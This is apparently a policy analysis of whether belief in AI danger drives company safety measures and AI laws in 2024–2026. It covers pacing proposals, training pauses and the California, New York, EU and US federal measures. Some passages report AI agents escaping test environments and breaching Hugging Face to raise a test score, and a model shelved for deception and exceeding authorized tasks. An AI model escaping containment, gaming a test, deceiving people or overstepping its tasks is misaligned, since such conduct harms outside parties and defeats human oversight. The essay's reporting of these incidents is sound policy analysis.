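Money explains some of the differences. Outside testers, safety researchers and long technical reports are expensive, and Mistral and Z.ai are much smaller than Google. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, most of them very large companies, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. But Google and Meta both rank below Anthropic in the institute's index despite many years of huge profits, and Alibaba is not poor either.

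The companies that signed the White House pledges first scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed two months later scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the pledges. If so, comparing signers with non-signers would exaggerate the pledges' effect.

Employees are another possible cause. A company with many safety researchers will probably produce both more warnings and more testing, even if its chief executive has no strong opinion. Belief would still affect safeguards, but it would be the belief of the people who do the work. This would help explain why OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, where reviewers praised the breadth of its tests, while Altman was sounding less worried than before. It would also explain why Musk's warnings have had so little effect at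 xAI.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what a company believes than public statements, which are unreliable. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, which suggests that it will sometimes forgo revenue for its principles. But that dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a company could object to those uses without expecting AI to escape human control.

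Nine companies are too few to separate all these influences statistically, so changes within one company may be better evidence. Between the winter and summer editions of the index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Musk's stated view of the danger stayed the same. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after its AI leadership changed and its chief AI scientist, the prominent skeptic Yann LeCun, left in November 2025. Its new framework covers more catastrophic risks, including loss of control. But Meta's grade improved only from D to D+, and it gained places partly because xAI and Z.ai got worse grades. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching, so Meta might have expanded its framework even if LeCun had stayed.

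## When companies come to agree on the danger, do the measures follow?

In September 2026 the leaders of three competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. If doubt about the danger had been the main obstacle to safety measures, their agreement should have led to many more of them. The companies' later actions are also evidence about why they had been racing.

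Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks AI companies race mainly because of what people in the industry believe and want. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he says too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down for this to be a coordination problem, in which everyone would like to go slowly but nobody dares to. He suspects some people would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. If Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, he expects its rivals would celebrate. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies.

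The other explanation is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. As in the race models described earlier, companies in this position would race even if they all thought the danger was grave.

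Karnofsky has a personal stake in this question, because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and his argument defends the company's decision to stay in the race. But it also predicts that leaders will slow down as more of them come to believe in the danger. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a change of belief would achieve much less. They would take the precautions that didn't put them at a competitive disadvantage, ask for a rule that bound everyone, and otherwise keep going.

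Both explanations could be partly right, because one company that doubts the danger can be enough to keep worried ones racing. They also lead to similar advice. Karnofsky himself says the only way to be really safe is to end the race and make everyone follow the same rules. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome such rules, while companies that doubt the danger would fight them.

### How opinion moved in 2026

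On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic later suspended two other models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could impose these delays without either company having to trust the other.

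On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

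But Anthropic was not willing to stop alone. According to Quartz, it argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field. A credible pause would need several well-funded companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic said this would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

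Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

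A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

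By early September, insiders were giving starker warnings. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

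Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

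Amodei already thought the danger was serious in 2023, when others called for a pause, but he doubted that a pause would do much good at the time. AI models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people much, so he thought researchers could not have learned enough from them to make use of the extra time. By 2026 the models had become capable enough to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

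Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman both said within hours that they agreed with Amodei, and that Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access.

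David Sacks, who objected to an antitrust waiver and an approval process (see above), replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could simply agree not to build superintelligence. According to Constantin, he also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example. Amodei had said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. If Sacks is right that the two companies need no waiver, antitrust law is a poor excuse for not agreeing. But an agreement between the two would not have bound Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

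### What the companies then did

By early December the companies had taken several steps, though they had taken nearly all of them separately.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Can one company do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some training | OpenAI did so twice | Yes |
| Delay or withhold a model | Anthropic delayed one, OpenAI shelved one | Yes |
| Let in outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic has started, OpenAI has promised | Yes |
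| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait | Yes |
| Review a model before each wider use | OpenAI requires it | Yes |
| Set common limits on capability | OpenAI's leaders have proposed them | No |
| Pace development internationally | Companies and employees have asked for it | No |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. Nolan reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level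 until it could build better controls. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the second pause began after another model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. The pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until 1 October. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Both followed OpenAI's own failures, so they look more like repairs than an attempt to give the rest of society time to prepare.

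The repairs did lead to lasting rules. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI said it was still working towards those. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases, cut frontier training off from the live internet, and begun requiring a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI says the stricter requirements slow its releases.

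Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did poorly on alignment tests. The reported problems included deception and a tendency to go beyond authorized tasks. Giving up a finished model is expensive, but a model with these faults would also have been hard to sell. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

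Anthropic is the clearest example of a company giving up time for safety. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no incident had forced the decision. Amodei, the CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

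Six weeks is only about 12% of the year that Amodei named as the lower end of a useful delay. The delay also holds back the frontier only if no rival moves ahead in the meantime. Anthropic's new waiting period has a similarly modest effect. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. If it trained four such models in a year, the waits would total 56 days, and researchers could keep working with older models during them.

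In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, who had written that progress would still seem fast. If AI is speeding up research, a company can hold back and still move faster than the year before. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company in that position is holding back.

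The outside evaluators could help with that problem. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they have started work at Anthropic. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology executives, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but can't punish it. Still, the report could help a rival decide whether to slow down too.

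Companies have discussed common limits on AI capability but have not adopted any. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposed metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The two companies agreed about the severity of the danger but were still arguing about which measure of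 capability would be effective.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written their fear of competitors into their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

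Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for dropping that promise. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

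An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment if necessary. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For as long as it keeps a significant lead, Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make its own strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

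Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. This may be the most dangerous case, and it is quite likely if the leading companies are usually only a few months apart. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and two of the rivals have excellent safeguards but the third has none. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. One company that doubts the danger can therefore release a worried company from its commitment, so Karnofsky's explanation and the prisoner's dilemma can both apply to the same decision.

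The policy does make this exception awkward to use. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and say what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, though that leaves the choice to its executives.

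Conditional promises could also help companies slow down together. If two companies each promised to hold back as long as the other did, neither would have to fear slowing down alone. But each would need to see what the other was doing, and Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Evaluators inside several companies could provide some of that information. Without them, the two companies might never get the evidence they were waiting for.

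### The argument that China would not slow down

When asked in September about slowing down, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Bessent was describing what may sound like a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, but he was also ranking losing to China above any danger from the technology itself. Someone with that ranking might refuse even a joint pause if there was any chance that China would cheat.

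Chinese developers are close enough for the worry to be reasonable. In July the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which outranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one broad ranking of text models at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights so anyone could run it. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks responded by praising "permissionless innovation". That fits poorly with his advice to Anthropic and OpenAI two months later, because if China is close enough to make regulating American companies dangerous, a voluntary slowdown by the two leaders would be dangerous too.

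This argument counts heavily against a long pause by American companies alone, but much less against a delay of a few weeks. It supports better protection of model weights, since a stolen model would help China catch up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation on safety, and the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not show that China would accept a slowdown, but neither government has offered a slowdown that the other could verify.

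### Which explanation fits better

For the companies whose leaders now say they are worried, the record fits the prisoner's dilemma better than it fits Karnofsky's explanation. The leaders agreed on the danger, but their companies did not slow down together. They mostly took precautions that delayed them by days or weeks, and asked governments for the rules and tools to do more. The slowdowns that officials imposed in the spring and summer took effect before the leaders had agreed on anything.

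However, Karnofsky was speaking in July 2025, before any of these events, and his description of the industry may have been more accurate then. OpenAI paused training only after the breach had alarmed its leaders, which suggests beliefs do affect what a company does. His explanation still fits people who don't want to slow down, including Bessent and perhaps the leaders of companies that have not joined the calls for pacing.

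The prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit Amodei perfectly either. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player would prefer that everyone stopped. Amodei wants a slower race, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic speeds up the race by trying to lead it. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that rivals copy, partly because job candidates tell those rivals which safety practices drew them to Anthropic. This works best when Anthropic is ahead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Worried companies therefore create some of the competitive pressure that other worried companies complain about.

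Companies also have a financial reason to keep going. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November, which Karpf takes as a sign that Amodei's concern has limits. A company worried about the danger might still want the money, for safety research or to keep up with competitors. But once it has sold shares on the promise of growth, it will find it harder to explain to shareholders why it has gone a year without a new model.

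The incidents of 2026 changed beliefs and incentives together, so it is hard to say which led the companies to act. The breach made a disaster seem more likely, but it also caused a scandal for OpenAI. The victim had gone to the police, and employees were threatening the company's reputation by resigning. OpenAI may also have had less to lose by pausing than before. According to Siddiqui, it was so short of computing power by September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training could free computers to serve customers. Once OpenAI had paused, Anthropic also had less to lose by delaying.

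How companies respond to proposed binding rules is a better test. OpenAI's September request to Congress fits the prisoner's dilemma. But that same month Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the industry's super PACs had fought over, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Fear of being the only company to slow down would not explain this opposition, since a state can apply the same audit rule to every large developer that does business there. OpenAI may want one national rule instead of many state ones, or it may have objected to the details of the bills.

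## Has disagreement about the danger stopped or weakened AI laws?

Legislators and governors who oppose an AI law may doubt the danger, doubt that the law would work, object to its cost, or want a different government to write the rule, and they often give several of these reasons. Following a provision from one bill to the next can show which reason matters most. If opponents accept a later version that costs less while scientists still disagree about the danger, cost was probably the bigger obstacle.

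### California's first attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 by a wide margin in August 2024. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, guard the models against theft, be able to shut them down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms, and required yearly outside audits of their compliance from 2026.

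Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. But if a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, backed the bill, which they considered a light measure for such a large risk. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said efforts to regulate AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk. Other prominent opponents had different reasons. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, feared that developers would stop publishing their models if they could be liable for what others did with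 them, and that this would hurt universities and small companies. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, wanted the law to target harmful uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

Of these three opponents, only LeCun objected mainly because he thought the danger was imaginary. Li's objection was about harms such as the loss of open research, and Ng's was about effectiveness. But a person's view of the danger also affects how much harm they will accept to prevent it. If Li had thought a catastrophe was as likely as Hinton did, she might have accepted some loss of open research.

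The companies' positions did not closely match their leaders' fears. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. OpenAI also argued that frontier safety was a matter for Congress. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so disbelief in the danger doesn't easily explain his company's opposition. Anthropic, whose leaders were the most worried, had helped to weaken the bill by objecting to an early version that let the state sue developers before any harm occurred. Wiener narrowed that power, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

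### A governor who accepted the danger

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill might not be effective. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, so he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody was using the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also hinted at economic concerns. He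 opened his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, and he warned against curtailing innovation.

In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms could be right, because a law can be too strict with harmless uses of large models and too lenient with dangerous small ones. But a governor who held both views would presumably want a law that covered more models.

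Doubt about the severity of the danger may still have influenced the veto by affecting how much evidence Newsom wanted. He compared SB 1047 unfavorably with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had just signed. At a conference twelve days earlier, he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. Someone who expected a catastrophe within a few years would have been less willing to wait for further analysis. Disagreement about severity therefore looks like a contributing cause of the veto but not the decisive one, because the legislature had passed the bill despite it and Newsom's stated reasons concerned the bill's design.

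### What had to go before Newsom would sign

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It has the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it focuses on large companies at least as much as SB 1047 did. If that focus had been the decisive reason for the 2024 veto, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53 does address one of his complaints by requiring a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend updates. But the largest changes from SB 1047 were to developers' duties and the consequences of not meeting them.

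| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, publish it with redactions and follow it | Write it, publish it and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
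| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million for a model trained with $1 billion of compute. The remaining provisions mostly require a company to disclose what it is doing, while the ones that were dropped could have stopped a release, created liability or let outsiders judge the company's work.

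In the 2023 survey of experts described earlier, 98% supported outside audits of models, about as much agreement as any measure has received. Wiener put audits back into a draft of SB 53, to start only in 2030, then removed them before the final vote. Expert disagreement about audits can hardly explain why the provision failed twice in two years. Audits cost money and expose companies' secrets, so companies had strong reasons to resist them however useful experts thought they were.

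Several participants changed position between SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic moved from cautious support to endorsement, and Meta opposed SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step. OpenAI had pressed Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European rules instead, but it welcomed SB 53 after he signed it. Fei-Fei Li co-led the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress remained opposed.

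The expert group thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, so beliefs were changing too. But LeCun and Hinton disagreed as much as ever, and SB 53 still passed. Under the decision rule used earlier, making a measure less burdensome wins support from people who think the chance of harm is small, and SB 53 seems to have worked this way. Disagreement about severity did not prevent the law, but it probably helped to limit how demanding the law could be.

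New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened within a few months. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's SB 53. The amendments kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul wanted the two states to have a common standard, a reason that concerns cost and jurisdiction and would not have mattered to an opponent who thought the danger was imaginary.

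Hochul was also under pressure from the federal government. That same month, President Trump had signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The department later intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A state that expects such a lawsuit has a reason to pass a modest law, whatever its governor thinks of the danger. By 2026, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* described an emerging consensus among lawmakers on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which the leading companies were mostly doing already.

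### Europe passed its law, then delayed a different part

The European Union's toughest fight over frontier models came in late 2023, when the AI Act was nearly finished. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves, saying they wanted European companies to be able to compete in a global AI race. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that France had proposed extending the act to these models only 18 months earlier. Between the two proposals, the French company Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

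Their objection was about competitiveness, and it mostly failed. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, even though Europe's experts were at least as divided about the danger as America's. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and test for severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Those duties took effect in August 2025.

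The EU later delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and controlling medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses like hiring, which were due in August 2026, by up to 16 months, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, which had a separate deadline, by up to a year. The Parliament and the member governments agreed to a delay in 2026. The Commission argued that the standards bodies had missed their deadlines, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing in detail how to comply. It also wanted to reduce costs for European business. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, had called for a pause in mid-2025 for similar reasons.

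Disagreement about the severity of AI risk seems to have played little part in the EU's delay. The EU kept the duties on frontier models on schedule, although experts disagree most about the risks from these models, and postponed rules about harms that hardly anyone calls imaginary, such as discrimination. Unfinished standards are a real obstacle, but they gave governments that disliked the cost a respectable reason to wait. Kraus also mentions pressure from industry lobbying and from the Trump administration, which lobbied against carrying out the act.

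### The argument from lack of evidence

The clearest dispute about severity was in the US federal government. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on frontier models. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Trump called off the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Musk and Zuckerberg have described the danger very differently in public, so they may have opposed the draft for different reasons.

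On 2 June, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the May draft. Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models can then give the government early access to them. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access before a developer shared the model with other trusted partners, and the final order cut this to 30. The final order also states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

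Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that Sacks defended this approach on television the following Monday. He said AI had become "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that was supposed to require government intervention, but that "there's very little evidence to support it". He added that the administration was open to evidence and would act if there was a problem, but that an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI could lose America its six-to-nine-month lead over China.

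The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none is coming. Suppose the worried view implied a 5% chance that AI would have caused a catastrophe by June 2026, and the skeptical view implied no chance. Someone who began undecided between them should then be only about 51% confident in the skeptical view. People who fear a loss of control mostly expect it from models more capable than today's, so they would also have predicted no catastrophe in 2025. Sacks has a stronger argument when he says that a government needs positive evidence before it imposes a costly restriction. But that argument is about the burden of proof, and someone could accept it while thinking the danger quite likely.

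Sacks did accept one danger, describing Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". The June order likewise sets up tests for cyber abilities, which officials had seen demonstrated, but none for loss of control or biological weapons. Disagreement about severity seems to have limited this measure by narrowing the range of dangers it covers.

Disagreement about the danger doesn't explain why the order was weak on cyberattacks. Officials who agreed that a model could be a weapon still made the scheme voluntary and shortened the access period by two-thirds because of China. Critics on opposite sides objected to how the order worked. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, said it wasn't really voluntary and could give officials more and more control over AI.

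### Agreement that something must be done

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have made large developers publish safety frameworks. It would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this clause focused on laws regulating the development of AI models. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

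Some of the opposition to the draft came from people who thought the danger was serious. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judges that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. This objection is about jurisdiction, and greater fear of AI would strengthen it, because people who want strict rules have more to lose when Congress overrides the states.

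On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements, which vary with the size of the developer, include independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September.

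Trump responded to the September warnings from Amodei, Altman and Musk by calling the issue a "hoax". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) quotes him dismissing the warnings as the work of people "bringing up things that won't happen". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could "self-police". *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Johnson also said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, and that Trump said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. If Trump is right about those powers, a new law would be unnecessary even if the danger were real.

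The Trump administration had also acted as though some models were too dangerous to release freely. Months before Trump called the issue a hoax, officials had delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two weeks after calling it a hoax, he presided over the companies' voluntary accord on audits. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House may have disliked a permanent law that limited its discretion as much as it doubted the danger.

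*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that lawmakers in both parties think more guardrails are needed, but even narrow attempts to add them have failed. Lawmakers who did not share Trump's doubts still disagreed about at least four things.

- **Strength.** John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a bill that Basu describes as requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the related committee talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared they would let the industry police itself.
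- **Preemption.** Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.
- **Which agency.** Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety in public view. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test models, and according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote.
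- **Who writes the rules.** Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" claim, thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could turn some of its rules into law.

Congress was also short of time. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no bill ready for a vote and had other priorities before the election. Rick Scott, another Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to do, such as balance a budget, and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI.

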